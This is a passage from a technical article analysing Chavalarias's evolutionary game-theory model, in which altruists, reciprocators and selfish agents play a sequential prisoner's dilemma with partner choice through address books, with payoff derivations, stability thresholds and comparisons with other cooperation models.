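# Reciprocators as a bridge from selfish populations to cooperation in evolutionary models with partner choice

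## The dilemma, the three types and the claim

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population whose members gain and lose by their dealings with each other. One of its standing puzzles is how cooperation could begin among agents who do not cooperate. David Chavalarias, in *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks* (2005), proposed a two-step answer for a world in which agents remember the partners who treated them well and can go back to them. A few altruists, who cooperate whatever the other side does, cannot spread among selfish agents, who cheat them and give nothing back. Reciprocators, who answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, act like selfish agents while nobody cooperates. They therefore earn the same as selfish agents, and their number rises and falls by chance. If it rises high enough, the next few altruists to arrive will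 find partners who repay them. Altruists then earn more than selfish agents, and cooperation spreads.

### A dilemma played in turns

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In Chavalarias's version a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get r each and two defectors get p each, where p is above 0 and r lies between p and 1. With p = 0.25 and r = 0.75, a player's own payoffs look like this:

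| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | r = 0.75 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | p = 0.25 |

Defection yields a higher payoff than cooperation whether the partner cooperates (1 versus 0.75) or defects (0.25 versus 0). Yet two defectors get 0.25 each, while two cooperators get 0.75 each.

The two numbers add up to 1 because Chavalarias sets r = 1 − p for most of his results, so p alone measures how hard the dilemma is. Someone who cooperates instead of defecting gives up p, whatever the partner does, and the partner gains 1 − p. At p = 0.25, the cooperator gives up 0.25 and the partner gains 0.75. At p = 0.45, the cooperator gives up 0.45 and the partner gains 0.55. At p = 0.5, the two amounts are equal, so cooperating produces no net gain.

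The cheated player's payoff of zero also matters. In many evolutionary models everyone plays equally often, so adding the same amount to every payoff does not change which behaviour wins. In Chavalarias's model, popular agents play more often than others and an agent's success is the sum of all it has earned, so a visit from a cheater leaves an altruist's total unchanged. If being cheated caused a loss, popularity would be a less certain advantage.

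Chavalarias's agents move one after the other. The first mover proposes C or D, and the second mover sees the proposal before answering. *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation* (2008), Chavalarias's revision of the earlier paper, gives the example of someone who posts a message on a friend's blog, where the friend may or may not reply. Gift exchange and trust have the same form.

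A second mover who wants only the highest payoff defects even after seeing the first mover's choice, earning 1 instead of 0.75 against C and 0.25 instead of 0 against D. A first mover who foresees this expects 0 from cooperating and 0.25 from defecting, and so defects. Two selfish agents who recognize each other as selfish therefore both defect, just as they would in the simultaneous game.

### Three ways to answer

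A first mover's best choice depends on how its partner will respond, so Chavalarias sorts agents into three types by their response. An *altruist* always cooperates, even after a defection. A *reciprocator* copies the first mover's move. A *selfish agent* always defects when responding.

| Second mover | Answer to C | Answer to D | First mover's payoff for C | First mover's payoff for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
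| Altruist | C | C | 0.75 | 1 |
| Reciprocator | C | D | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Selfish agent | D | D | 0 | 0.25 |

A first mover seeking its own gain would defect against an altruist or a selfish agent and cooperate with a reciprocator. So a selfish agent in this model cooperates first whenever it expects to gain by doing so. With a stranger, it can base that expectation only on the proportions of the three types in the population, which Chavalarias assumes every agent knows. Reciprocators make the same calculation and reach the same decision, while altruists always cooperate first.

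The argument builds on a similarity shown in the table. Reciprocators and selfish agents respond the same way to D and differ only in their response to C. In a population without altruists, and with too few reciprocators to make cooperating with a stranger worthwhile, no first mover plays C, so the two types behave identically and earn the same payoffs. Their payoffs differ if there are any altruists, because a reciprocator gets 0.75 when an altruist cooperates first, whereas a selfish agent gets 1.

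### How the types spread

To say that a type "spreads" one needs a rule that turns payoffs into numbers of agents. Chavalarias uses the standard one, replicator dynamics. In every period a small fraction of the agents dies. For each death the model draws a parent from the population, with a probability proportional to what that agent earned in the period, and a newcomer of the parent's type takes the empty place. The size of the population stays constant. If x is a type's share of the population, π its average payoff and π̄ the average payoff of everybody, then its expected share among the newcomers is

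x′ = x · π / π̄

A type's share of the newcomers is its present share multiplied by the ratio of its earnings to the average. A type that makes up 20% of the population and earns 0.6 when the average is 0.5 will supply 24% of the newcomers, so its share will grow. Chavalarias is cautious about applying this rule to people, whose habits need not spread in proportion to what they earn. He uses it as a hard test, because under it selection works directly against anyone who forgoes a payoff.

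Under this formula, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so it can appear only through mutation, migration or experiment. A type that earns exactly the average keeps the same share.

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a population that uses it can resist any small group of newcomers who use a different one. E(A, B) is the payoff to an agent playing A against an agent playing B. The resident strategy S is stable against a mutant M if E(S, S) is greater than E(M, S), which means residents do better against each other than mutants do against residents. If those two payoffs are equal, S is still stable if E(S, M) is greater than E(M, M), because mutants then fall behind once they are common enough to meet each other.

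When p = 0.25 and every agent moves first once and second about once per period, a single altruist among selfish agents earns 0, both when it proposes cooperation and when it answers a defection. The selfish agents earn 0.25 each time, about 0.5 in all, so selfishness passes the first part of the test. A single reciprocator also earns about 0.5, because it defects first and answers defection with defection. The second part of the test does not separate reciprocators from selfish agents either, because two reciprocators who meet as strangers also defect against each other, at least while reciprocators are few. Selection neither favors nor eliminates such a newcomer, which is called a *neutral mutant*. A selfish population is therefore evolutionarily stable against altruists but not against reciprocators.

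A neutral mutant's share should stay constant under the formula. This is correct for an infinite population, where chance effects average out. In a finite population, the random choice of parents can raise or lower a type's share, which biologists call neutral drift. Drift may end in *fixation*, when one type has taken over the whole population. If all agents earn the same, each of the N agents now alive is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones, so a single neutral mutant reaches fixation with probability 1/N. That is 1 in 500 for a population of 500, the size Chavalarias used in some of his simulations. Reciprocators don't need to reach fixation, since a share well short of the whole population can be enough to let altruists in. There is still some tension in the argument, because Chavalarias derives his payoffs for an infinite population, but the first step of his scenario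 can only happen in a finite one.

### Choosing partners and disciplining them

Reciprocity is best known from a different setting, which Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton studied in work published in 1981. Two players are paired at random and play the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma many times in a row. Neither can leave, and a player can punish a cheat only by defecting in later rounds. This can be enough to deter cheating if the relationship is likely to last. Let w be the chance that there is another round after the current one. Against tit for tat, the strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move, a player who always defects gets 1 in the first round and p in every later round, while a steady cooperator gets r in every round. Always defecting does no better than cooperating if w is at least (1 − r)/(1 − p), which is one third when p = 0.25 and r = 0.75.

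With *partner choice*, agents have some influence over whom they deal with. They may pick, refuse or leave partners, so a cheat can lose partners without anyone retaliating. Much of the literature that Chavalarias responds to used a mechanism called choice and refusal, which Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion introduced in 1994. In their model, each player keeps an estimate of the payoff it can expect from every other player, seeks out those with high estimates and refuses those below a threshold. Cooperators end up dealing mostly with each other, and these cliques protect them from exploitation.

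In Chavalarias's model, a first mover can return to a past partner who cooperated, but a second mover cannot refuse anyone, including cheats. Agents also do not share information about each other's reputations, because reliable sharing would itself be a form of cooperation that needs explaining. Altruists benefit because agents who have found them cooperative come back, and reciprocators who come back cooperate. Chavalarias calls this popularity, as opposed to cliquishness, and finds that cooperation can hold even where altruists interact more with selfish agents and reciprocators than with other altruists.

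The reciprocator in this model both disciplines a partner within a single exchange, by answering defection with defection, and chooses partners, by going back to those who cooperated.

### Where the claim comes from

In experiments where people play the prisoner's dilemma for money, some mostly defect, some cooperate if the other player did, and a fair number cooperate regardless. Ahn, Chavalarias and Lazar wanted to explain how these three types could coexist, and above all how unconditional cooperators could survive alongside people who exploit them. *Endogenous Network Formation and the Evolution of Preferences*, published in 2003 in workshop proceedings from Argonne National Laboratory, presents their model. Chavalarias thought research on choice and refusal had drifted away from this problem. That research showed how conditional cooperation might arise, whereas the older question was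 about altruism.

His 2005 paper adopted the model, worked out approximate formulas for what each type earns, and used them to study how cooperation could start as well as how it could last. Chavalarias later criticized several network models of the time for starting with populations in which at least half the agents already cooperated. Such models can show that cooperation lasts once it exists, but they explain little about how it starts.

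The argument has the same structure in both versions. With only altruists and selfish agents, an all-selfish population is evolutionarily stable, so a few altruists always fail. With only reciprocators and selfish agents, evolution is neutral until reciprocators reach a rather high share, which is one third at p = 0.25. Above that share, cooperating first with a stranger is advantageous. Chavalarias does not rule out that drift might carry reciprocators past this point and start cooperation without altruists, but he thinks this unlikely in a large population because drift is so slow. He concludes that selfish agents, reciprocators and altruists together are a "minimal set" for the emergence of cooperation.

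The two-step route was "the only plausible scenario" in the 2005 version and "the most probable scenario" in the 2008 version. The later phrase fits the argument better, because a proof that altruists fail against selfish agents shows that something else must be present, but not that it must be reciprocators or that they must arrive by drift. Chavalarias himself warned that general results can hardly be obtained without precisely defining which strategies are allowed.

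Chavalarias simulated the scenario with 1,000 agents over 25,000 periods at p = 0.25, starting from 80% selfish agents, 19% reciprocators and 1% altruists. The altruists spread, and the population ended up circling around a mixture of all three types. The run supports the second step of the scenario, but it gives no evidence on the first, because Chavalarias put the 19% of reciprocators in at the start as the supposed result of an earlier drift.

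The claim therefore raises three questions, each of which depends on the answer to the one before. Is a third type needed, or could altruists invade a population made up only of selfish agents? If it is needed, how does it arise by chance, and how long does that take? How large must the share of reciprocators be to sustain a few altruists?

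## How the model with address books works

The answers to all three questions depend on what each type earns, and in Chavalarias's model an agent's earnings depend on who visits it. Address books govern these visits. An agent's book lists its *contacts*, the partners who cooperated when it moved first, and the agent can return to them. Contacts need not be mutual, so a selfish agent can list an altruist whom it cheats in every period, even though the altruist does not list the selfish agent.

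### One period, step by step

Chavalarias builds every period from the same steps.

1. Every agent moves first exactly once. With probability 1 − e it may choose its partner from its address book. With probability e, or whenever the book is empty, chance picks the partner from the whole population.
2. The first mover proposes C or D.
3. Every agent answers everyone who came to it, so it may move second many times in a period or not at all.
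4. A first mover whose partner cooperated writes the partner's name in its book, even if it defected itself.
5. Each agent adds up its payoffs from the period, for first and second moves together.
6. Each agent dies with probability 1 − θ, whatever it earned, and the survivors delete the dead from their books.
7. Newcomers replace the dead by the replicator rule and start with empty books.

Earnings affect only births. With θ = 0.99 and 500 agents, about five agents die each period, so the shares of the types change slowly compared with how fast an agent fills its book.

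Chavalarias interprets e as an error in the search for a partner, or as the chance that an agent needs a skill that none of its contacts has. At e = 1 the books are useless and the model becomes the usual one with random partners. The limit of one first move represents limited time, since nobody can write an unlimited number of personal e-mails. Answers have no such limit.

The rules of behaviour for all three types fit into one table, in which a "stranger" is any partner that chance has picked.

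| Type | First move to a contact | First move to a stranger | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Picks any contact, plays C | C | C |
| Reciprocator | Picks any contact, plays C | C if δ > p/r, otherwise D | Copies the first mover |
| Selfish agent | Looks for an altruist and plays D; plays C if it knows only reciprocators | C if δ > p/r, otherwise D | D |

The condition in the third column comes from comparing two expected payoffs. Cooperating with a stranger yields r if the stranger is an altruist or a reciprocator, so E(C) = (γ + δ)r. Defecting yields 1 against an altruist and p against anyone else, so E(D) = γ + (1 − γ)p. With r = 1 − p, E(D) equals p + γr, and cooperation has the higher expected payoff exactly when δr > p. The 2005 version of the paper has a different E(D) because Chavalarias mistakenly counted reciprocators among the agents one can cheat, although a reciprocator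 answers defection with defection. With r = 1 − p, the mistaken formula implies that cooperating with a stranger never has the higher expected payoff, which contradicts the threshold given in the same paper. The 2008 version has the correct E(D).

At p = 0.3 this cooperation threshold is 0.43. Below it, everyone except the altruists defects against strangers. A population of selfish agents starts below the threshold, and the rest of this section covers that case. The address books then fill unevenly.

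| First mover | Meets an altruist | Meets a reciprocator | Meets a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist, plays C | Adds the name | Adds the name | Adds nothing |
| Reciprocator, plays D | Adds the name | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Selfish agent, plays D | Adds the name | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |

An altruist can collect both altruists and reciprocators as contacts. The other types can collect only altruists, because only an altruist cooperates with someone who has just defected. A reciprocator therefore begins its dealings with an altruist by defecting. It then returns and cooperates, although it has seen that the altruist would tolerate more defection. Each return earns the reciprocator r instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, so at p = 0.3 it gives up 0.3 each time. Chavalarias derives how each type treats strangers from a calculation of gain, but how it treats contacts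 is part of the type's definition. Much of what altruists earn depends on the rule for contacts.

### The chance of having a useful contact

An agent can go back to someone only if it has already met someone worth going back to. Suppose that a share λ of the population consists of agents whom it would list. For selfish agents and reciprocators λ = γ, and for altruists λ = γ + δ. An agent with an empty book meets one random partner per period as first mover, so the chance that it has found nobody after t periods is (1 − λ)^t. Because every agent survives each period with probability θ, a share (1 − θ)θ^t of the population has age t. Summing over all ages gives the share of agents who have found nobody:

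(1 − θ) · Σ θ^t (1 − λ)^t = (1 − θ) / (1 − (1 − λ)θ)

The chance of having a useful contact is the rest:

P(λ) = 1 − (1 − θ) / (1 − (1 − λ)θ)

The formula is easier to read as λθ / (1 − θ + λθ). The chance is one half when λθ equals 1 − θ, which at θ = 0.99 happens when about 1% of the population is worth listing.

| Share worth listing (λ) | θ = 0.5 (life of 2 periods) | θ = 0.9 (10 periods) | θ = 0.99 (100 periods) |
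|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Long lives therefore matter a great deal, because an agent that lives for 100 periods and needs ten to find an altruist can benefit from the meeting for another ninety. If agents live for only two periods, their address books are nearly always empty.

The formula slightly overestimates the chance that an agent has a useful contact, because it includes agents whose only contact has died and who have not yet found another. Chavalarias considers this harmless as long as e, θ and λ are not too small, because agents who often try strangers collect spare contacts. The error is largest when altruists are very rare. In the extreme case e = 0, an agent with one living contact never looks for a second. It gains a contact at a rate λ, loses it at a rate 1 − θ, and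 itself dies at a rate 1 − θ, so the chance of having a contact is about λ / (λ + 2(1 − θ)). For λ = 0.01 and θ = 0.99 that is one third, while the formula gives one half. The gap is smaller at λ = 0.1, where the two figures are 0.83 and 0.91.

### What each type earns

Chavalarias calculates the average payoff of each type for an infinite population, on the assumption that the shares of the types hardly change during one agent's life. The results are easier to follow with two abbreviations. Let k be the chance that a selfish agent or a reciprocator spends its first move on a contact, and K the chance that an altruist does:

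k = (1 − e) · P(γ)

K = (1 − e) · P(γ + δ)

The average payoffs per period are then as follows. Chavalarias prints the same formulas with P written out and the terms collected.

π(selfish) = k + (1 − k)[γ + (1 − γ)p] + (1 − k)(1 − γ)p + (1 − K)γ

π(reciprocator) = kr + (1 − k)[γ + (1 − γ)p] + (1 − k)(1 − γ)p + (1 − K)γr + Krγ/(γ + δ)

π(altruist) = Kr + (1 − K)(γ + δ)r + (1 − K)γr + Krγ/(γ + δ) + krδ/γ

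A selfish agent earns k by going back to an altruist and cheating it for a payoff of 1. When it tries a stranger instead, it gets 1 from an altruist and p from anyone else, which gives the term in square brackets. The last two terms are its income from answering. Of the agents who turn up by chance, selfish agents and reciprocators defect, which leaves it with p, and altruists cooperate, so it cheats them for 1. Nobody comes back to a selfish agent, because nobody lists one in their address book.

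The reciprocator's payoff formula differs from the selfish agent's in three places. The reciprocator gets r instead of 1 both when it returns to an altruist and when an altruist comes to it by chance. Unlike selfish agents, it also gets return visits from altruists. Returning altruists divide their visits evenly among altruists and reciprocators, and the reciprocator gets r from each visit, which adds Krγ/(γ + δ) to its payoff.

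The altruist earns r on each return to a contact, and r from a stranger if the stranger is an altruist or a reciprocator. It also earns r from every altruist who comes to it, by chance or on a return visit. The term krδ/γ is its payoff from returning reciprocators, since there are δ/γ reciprocators for every altruist and a share k of them is on the way to an altruist they already know. The formula omits all other visitors because they defect and the altruist earns nothing from them.

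The income from returning reciprocators is (1 − e)rθδ / (1 − θ + θγ). It rises as altruists become rarer, because the same number of reciprocators then visits fewer altruists. If there are enough reciprocators, this income may allow the first few altruists to invade.

At e = 1 both k and K are zero, and with r = 1 − p a selfish agent earns 2p − rδ more than an altruist. Since δ is below p/r, this difference is always greater than p. So altruists earn less when partners meet at random, as in the standard result, and any advantage for them has to come from the address books.

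### A worked case and the simulation

To test the formulas, Chavalarias simulated 500 agents with θ = 0.99, e = 0.3 and p = 0.3, which makes r = 0.7. All ten runs started with 10% altruists, 10% reciprocators and 80% selfish agents, so only one first mover in ten cooperated initially. For this starting mix, the formulas give these payoffs per period, rounded to two decimals.

| Source of income | Altruist | Reciprocator | Selfish agent |
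|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first, to a contact | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Moving first, to a stranger | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Answering agents who come back | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Answering agents who come by chance | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Altruists earn less than selfish agents from their own first moves (0.51 against 0.77) but more from their answers (0.70 against 0.13). Their total of 1.21 is above the population average of 0.94, so they account for about 13% of the newcomers at the start, and their share grows. Reciprocators earn almost exactly the average and roughly hold their share.

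The results change as altruists spread. With 40% altruists and 10% reciprocators, the formulas give 1.19 for reciprocators, 1.18 for altruists and 1.05 for selfish agents. Reciprocators now benefit from the many altruists who return to them, while altruists must share the few reciprocators who return.

In the simulations, the selfish agents disappeared. The population moved to a mixture of altruists and reciprocators in which everyone cooperated, and the ten runs stayed close to the path that Chavalarias had calculated for an infinite population. Chavalarias attributes the remaining differences mainly to chance, since the average payoff of a type with only a few members can be far from its expected value. The calculated shares changed little within 100 periods, the average length of a life, which supports the assumption that an agent's surroundings stay roughly constant while it lives. The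 payoff of every type, including selfish agents, rose as cooperation spread.

The agreement between the simulation and the formulas shows that the formulas' approximations are good enough at these settings. It does not show whether the rules are realistic, because both use the same rules. The runs also began with about 50 altruists and 50 reciprocators, so they do not test whether altruists can spread when there are only a few of them.

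### Popularity and its price

The altruists' lead comes from the popularity described earlier. They also make contacts faster than the other types, because they cooperate with strangers. Chavalarias found that selfish agents have the fewest interactions per period and altruists the most, especially when altruists are rare.

The comparison understates the difference. The formula for the altruists' activity in the paper's appendix includes return visits from reciprocators and other altruists, but omits those from selfish agents, who come back to cheat. These visits don't affect the altruist's payoff, but they do take place. Every agent makes one visit per period, so each must receive one on average, yet at the starting point of the simulations the printed formula accounts for only about half of the visits.

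With the missing visits added, an altruist there receives 6.4 visits per period, about 5.4 from selfish agents, 0.7 from reciprocators and 0.4 from other altruists. An altruist then has 7.4 interactions per period and a selfish agent 1.4, a ratio of more than five to one. The printed formula gives 1.7 to one. In the 2005 version, Chavalarias used the uncorrected figures to argue that the altruists' workload was reasonable, which is harder to maintain with the corrected ones. If altruists made up only 1% of the population and reciprocators 10%, about 30 cheats would return to each altruist every period. Chavalarias limits the time for first moves but not for answers. If the limit also covered answers, cheats could crowd out visitors who cooperate.

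This lead depends heavily on the payoff of zero for being cheated. In the worked case, an altruist earns 0.31 more than a selfish agent, and others cheat it about 5.7 times per period, mostly on return visits. A loss of 0.055 each time, less than a tenth of the payoff from mutual cooperation, would erase its lead.

### Cooperators who keep to each other

In models with choice and refusal, players can refuse to play with partners who have treated them badly. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 30 players over 150 rounds per generation. The payoff was 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a defector got 5 from a cooperator, who got 0. Every player at first expected a payoff of 3 from everyone. After each game, it replaced its expectation of that partner with 0.7 times the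 old value plus 0.3 times the payoff it had just received. Each player made one offer per round and refused offers from players whose expected payoff was below 1.6. If a partner defects once on a cooperator, the cooperator's expectation falls from 3 to 2.1 and it keeps playing with that partner. After a second defection in a row, its expectation falls to 1.47 and it refuses all further offers from that player.

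Besides refusal, these simulations differ from Chavalarias's model in how they measure success. They use a player's average payoff per payoff received, not the sum, so extra games do not in themselves help a player. The altruist in the worked case would come last by this measure, because its 1.21 comes from 7.4 interactions, an average of 0.16, while the selfish agent averages 0.66. Being chosen often by cheats would keep its average low, so it would need to be able to refuse them.

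The anthropologists Hruschka and Henrich (2006) protected cooperators in a different way in *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation*. Their agents play one game per round, and two agents can pair up by choice only if each prefers the other. In most of the simulations, each agent can remember up to three partners. Those left without a preferred partner play someone at random from the same pool. The most successful strategy, which Hruschka and Henrich call the *cliquer*, forgives a trusted partner the occasional defection. It cooperates with strangers until its memory is full, then defects against everyone except its partners. Cliquers displaced pure defectors even when only 8 of the 400 agents started as cliquers.

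Hruschka and Henrich also tested a strategy called out-for-tat, which cooperates with every stranger and abandons any partner that defects. Without errors, it too could invade. When agents carried out the wrong action 5% of the time, defectors drove it to extinction. When only the matching sometimes failed, it survived beside the defectors but could not replace them. Cooperating with strangers was a weakness in this model, but in Chavalarias's model it is how altruists build up their contacts. A cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 in both models. But when an agent has only one game per round, playing a cheat can mean missing a game with a friend, which does not happen in Chavalarias's model.

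Both models allow for failures in finding a chosen partner, but their error rates have different meanings. In Chavalarias's model, e = 0.7 means that an agent has to deal with a random partner in at least 70% of its first moves. In Hruschka and Henrich's model, the matching error applies to each preferred partner separately, and an agent that misses one can try the next. At an error rate of 0.7, an agent with three willing and available partners misses all of them in about 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). This explains why memory for only one or two partners gave cooperators no advantage over defectors at that error rate.

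The contrast between popularity and cliques is less clear in the choice-and-refusal simulations. *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock, 1994) maps who played whom in 100 runs of such a model. About three quarters of the runs ended in full cooperation, with no cliques. In those runs, every player came to expect the same payoff from every other player and chose partners at random. Separate clusters appeared mainly among players who defected once when they met and cooperated afterwards. These players settled on the partner they had played most often, so the network split into several small groups.

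Such a population could also produce a popular individual. Smucker and colleagues called players who defect on the first meeting and then cooperate "Bobs", and a rare mutant who always cooperates with them "Raquel". Each Bob cheats Raquel once and, because that scores so well, comes back to her for the rest of the generation. Her 29 early losses are few compared with some 4,000 games of mutual cooperation, and she averages about 2.98. The Bobs average about 2.8 because they spend their early rounds defecting against each other. As Raquel has offspring, the Bobs spread their visits over more Raquels, and each Raquel has fewer cooperative games to offset her losses. Usually the Bobs overtake the Raquels before there are ten of them, and the Raquels die out.

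So a cooperator can benefit from being sought after even when success is measured by average payoff. The mechanism differs from the one in Chavalarias's model, however. Raquel's visitors cheat her once and then cooperate, while most of the altruist's visitors cheat it for as long as both live.

### Hubs and authorities

To look for evidence of popularity in the network itself, Chavalarias used two terms from Jon Kleinberg's work on linked networks such as web pages. An *authority* is a member that many good hubs point to, and a *hub* is a member that points to many good authorities. In the model, the owner of an address book points to each contact in it, so an authority is an agent listed in many well-filled books, and a hub is an agent whose book lists many sought-after agents. If altruists succeeded by forming cliques, some of them should be both, since they would list each other.

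Chavalarias drew the network of a population of 100 agents with θ = 0.99, e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, settings at which all three types can coexist. The ten strongest authorities were all altruists. The ten strongest hubs were all selfish agents or reciprocators, so the two groups did not overlap. In the 2005 version, Chavalarias suggested that researchers could look for this pattern in data on real networks to find out whether popularity or cliques sustain cooperation there.

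The result for authorities follows directly from the rules. While first movers defect against strangers, selfish agents and reciprocators can list only altruists, so altruists are bound to collect the most entries. The result for hubs is more puzzling. An altruist meets other altruists at random about as often as anyone else does and lists them too, so nothing in the rules gives it fewer altruists in its book than a selfish agent has. For these settings the formulas predict that altruists make up about a quarter of the population. If type made no difference to who becomes a hub, ten hubs without any altruists would occur by chance in about 4% of such networks. The published picture is a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether the pattern is regular.

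One-way links would be stronger evidence of popularity. In Hruschka and Henrich's model, two agents can pair up by choice only if each has the other in its memory. In Chavalarias's model, at least while selfish agents are in the majority, most of the entries that point to an altruist belong to agents that the altruist does not list in return.

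## Altruists facing only selfish agents

A lone altruist among selfish agents earns 0 per period, while a selfish agent earns about 2p. Address books do not help the altruist. Nobody cooperates with it, so its own book stays empty, and selfish agents come back only to cheat it. Since the model draws parents in proportion to their earnings, the altruist leaves no offspring.

Chavalarias states this as a theorem: in an infinite population of selfish agents and altruists, the all-selfish state is evolutionarily stable. The proof expands the difference between the two payoffs in powers of γ, the share of altruists. Near γ = 0, after simplification, it reads

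π(altruist) − π(selfish) ≈ −2p + γ(1 − e)θ / (1 − θ)

The first term is negative whenever p is above 0, and it outweighs the second when γ is small enough. Chavalarias concludes that a few altruists can never start cooperation in a large selfish population. He adds that, for some values of e and p, altruists can often maintain themselves once their share passes a threshold, but he does not say where the threshold lies.

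The claim that altruists "need" a third type could mean that they need it to enter a population while they are rare, or that they need it to persist even when they are common. The theorem settles only whether they need it to enter.

### Where altruists break even

The payoff formulas of the previous section also answer the question about persistence, if one sets the share of reciprocators δ to zero. Every contact is then an altruist, and both types spend the same share k of their first moves on contacts. With r = 1 − p the payoffs become

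π(altruist) = 2r[k + (1 − k)γ]

π(selfish) = k + 2(1 − k)[γ + (1 − γ)p]

and the difference between them is simply k − 2p.

This difference has three parts. When they move first, both types find altruists equally often, so their payoffs differ only by the p that the altruist gives up by cooperating. The altruist gives up p again on each of the 1 − k visits per period it receives by chance. It also receives k visits per period from altruists who know it, each worth 1 − p, while nobody returns to a selfish agent. The sum −p − (1 − k)p + k(1 − p) equals k − 2p. Returning cheats add nothing to the sum because the altruist earns 0 from them.

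Altruists therefore come out ahead when they spend more than a share 2p of their first moves on contacts. Since k = (1 − e)P(γ), this happens above the share

γ* = 2p(1 − θ) / [θ(1 − e − 2p)]

For e = 0.3, p = 0.3 and θ = 0.99, this equals 0.006 / 0.099, or about 6%. The table shows the two types at these settings, from an all-selfish to an all-altruist population. Its last column gives the altruists' lead at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25.

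| Share of altruists | Altruist earns | Selfish agent earns | Altruists' lead | Lead at e = 0.7, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 6.1% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.91 | +0.04 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.09 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Close to 100% | 1.40 | 1.31 | +0.09 | −0.20 |

The linear approximation in Chavalarias's proof holds only when the share of altruists is close to zero. An agent with one contact gains little from a second, so the benefit of meeting more altruists soon levels off. Extending the approximation to larger shares would put the break-even point at 0.9%, which is far too low. At that share, altruists earn only about 0.47 per period, against 0.74 for selfish agents.

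The 6% figure is somewhat too low because the formulas ignore agents whose only contact has died. Including them raises the break-even share to about 9%. Both figures also assume that agents have had time to fill their books. Altruists who arrive together with empty books would need to start somewhat above the threshold, because at first they deal with strangers like everyone else.

The simulation at e = 0.3 and p = 0.3 began with 10% reciprocators and 10% altruists, slightly above the share at which altruists could have gained without reciprocators. The reciprocators made the altruists' lead much larger, 0.31 instead of 0.04, but the run does not show that the altruists depended on them.

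At e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, however, agents use their books for at most 30% of their first moves. Altruists would need more than 50% to outperform selfish agents, so they lose at every share of the population, even when nearly everyone is an altruist. Chavalarias used these settings in the other simulation and found a lasting mixture of altruists, reciprocators and selfish agents. At these settings, altruists need reciprocators to persist as well as to enter the population.

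### What a cheat earns among altruists

The condition for persistence follows from the payoffs. In a population of only altruists, each agent makes one first move per period and responds to one on average. It earns r from each, for a total of 2r per period.

A single selfish entrant earns 1 from its first move because it defects while every partner cooperates. It also earns 1 from every agent that visits it, but no altruist lists it as a contact, so agents visit it only by chance. When agents live long, nearly everyone has a contact and makes a chance visit only with probability e, so the entrant gets about e visits per period and earns about 1 + e in total. Including θ, the exact total is 2 − θ(1 − e).

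Altruists resist the entrant if 2r is greater than 1 + e. With r = 1 − p, this becomes 2 − 2p > 1 + e, or

e < 1 − 2p

Altruists can hold out against selfish entrants if chance picks the partner in a small enough share of first moves, e. The limit is about 40% at p = 0.3 and about 10% at p = 0.45. With e = 0.3 and p = 0.3, the altruist earns 1.40 and the entrant 1.31, but with e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, the altruist earns 1.50 and the entrant 1.70. Altruists never punish the entrant in this model. The entrant loses only the regular visitors it would have had as a cooperator, and that loss is too small to deter it if most visits are random.

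Shorter lives make the condition stricter, since the exact limit is e < 1 − 2p/θ. At e = 0.3 and p = 0.3, agents must live for more than seven periods on average for altruists to resist cheats at all. If agents live for ten periods on average, altruists do as well as cheats only when they make up 67% of the population.

The same condition decides whether a break-even share exists below 100%, because k rises steadily with the share of altruists. Without reciprocators, altruists therefore either lose at every share or lose below the threshold and win above it. Neither case allows a stable mixture of altruists and selfish agents, because any small departure from the threshold grows. The lasting mixtures that Chavalarias set out to explain require reciprocators. He found them roughly along the line p = 0.5 − 0.35e, which for any e above 0 lies where altruists would lose to selfish agents without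 reciprocators.

### How many is a few?

The break-even share varies widely with the difficulty of the dilemma and with the amount of random matching. For θ = 0.99 the formula gives these values:

| | e = 0 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| p = 0.2 | 0.7% | 1.3% | None |
| p = 0.3 | 1.5% | 6.1% | None |
| p = 0.4 | 4.0% | None | None |

Counting the deaths of contacts raises these shares by a factor of about 1.4 to 2. Even so, at p = 0.1 and e = 0.3, about five altruists in a population of 500 would be enough. A few mutants or migrants alive at the same time could reach that number. At p = 0.3 and e = 0.3, more than forty would be needed, and selection would work against altruists until they reached that number.

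Chavalarias's "never" is therefore correct for an infinite population, where any small number of altruists makes up a zero share. In a finite population, it is a good approximation when the dilemma is hard or partners often meet by chance, but a poor one when the dilemma is mild and agents can nearly always return to their contacts. The case for a third type is strongest when p and e are high.

### Assortment

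The failure of the first altruists is an instance of a more general result. *Assortment* means that cooperators deal with cooperators more often than chance would bring about. Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, restate the classic model, which Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza published in 1982. A share m of the population meets only partners of its own type, and the rest meet partners at random. If cooperating costs the cooperator c and gives the partner b, cooperation can evolve when

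c < b · m

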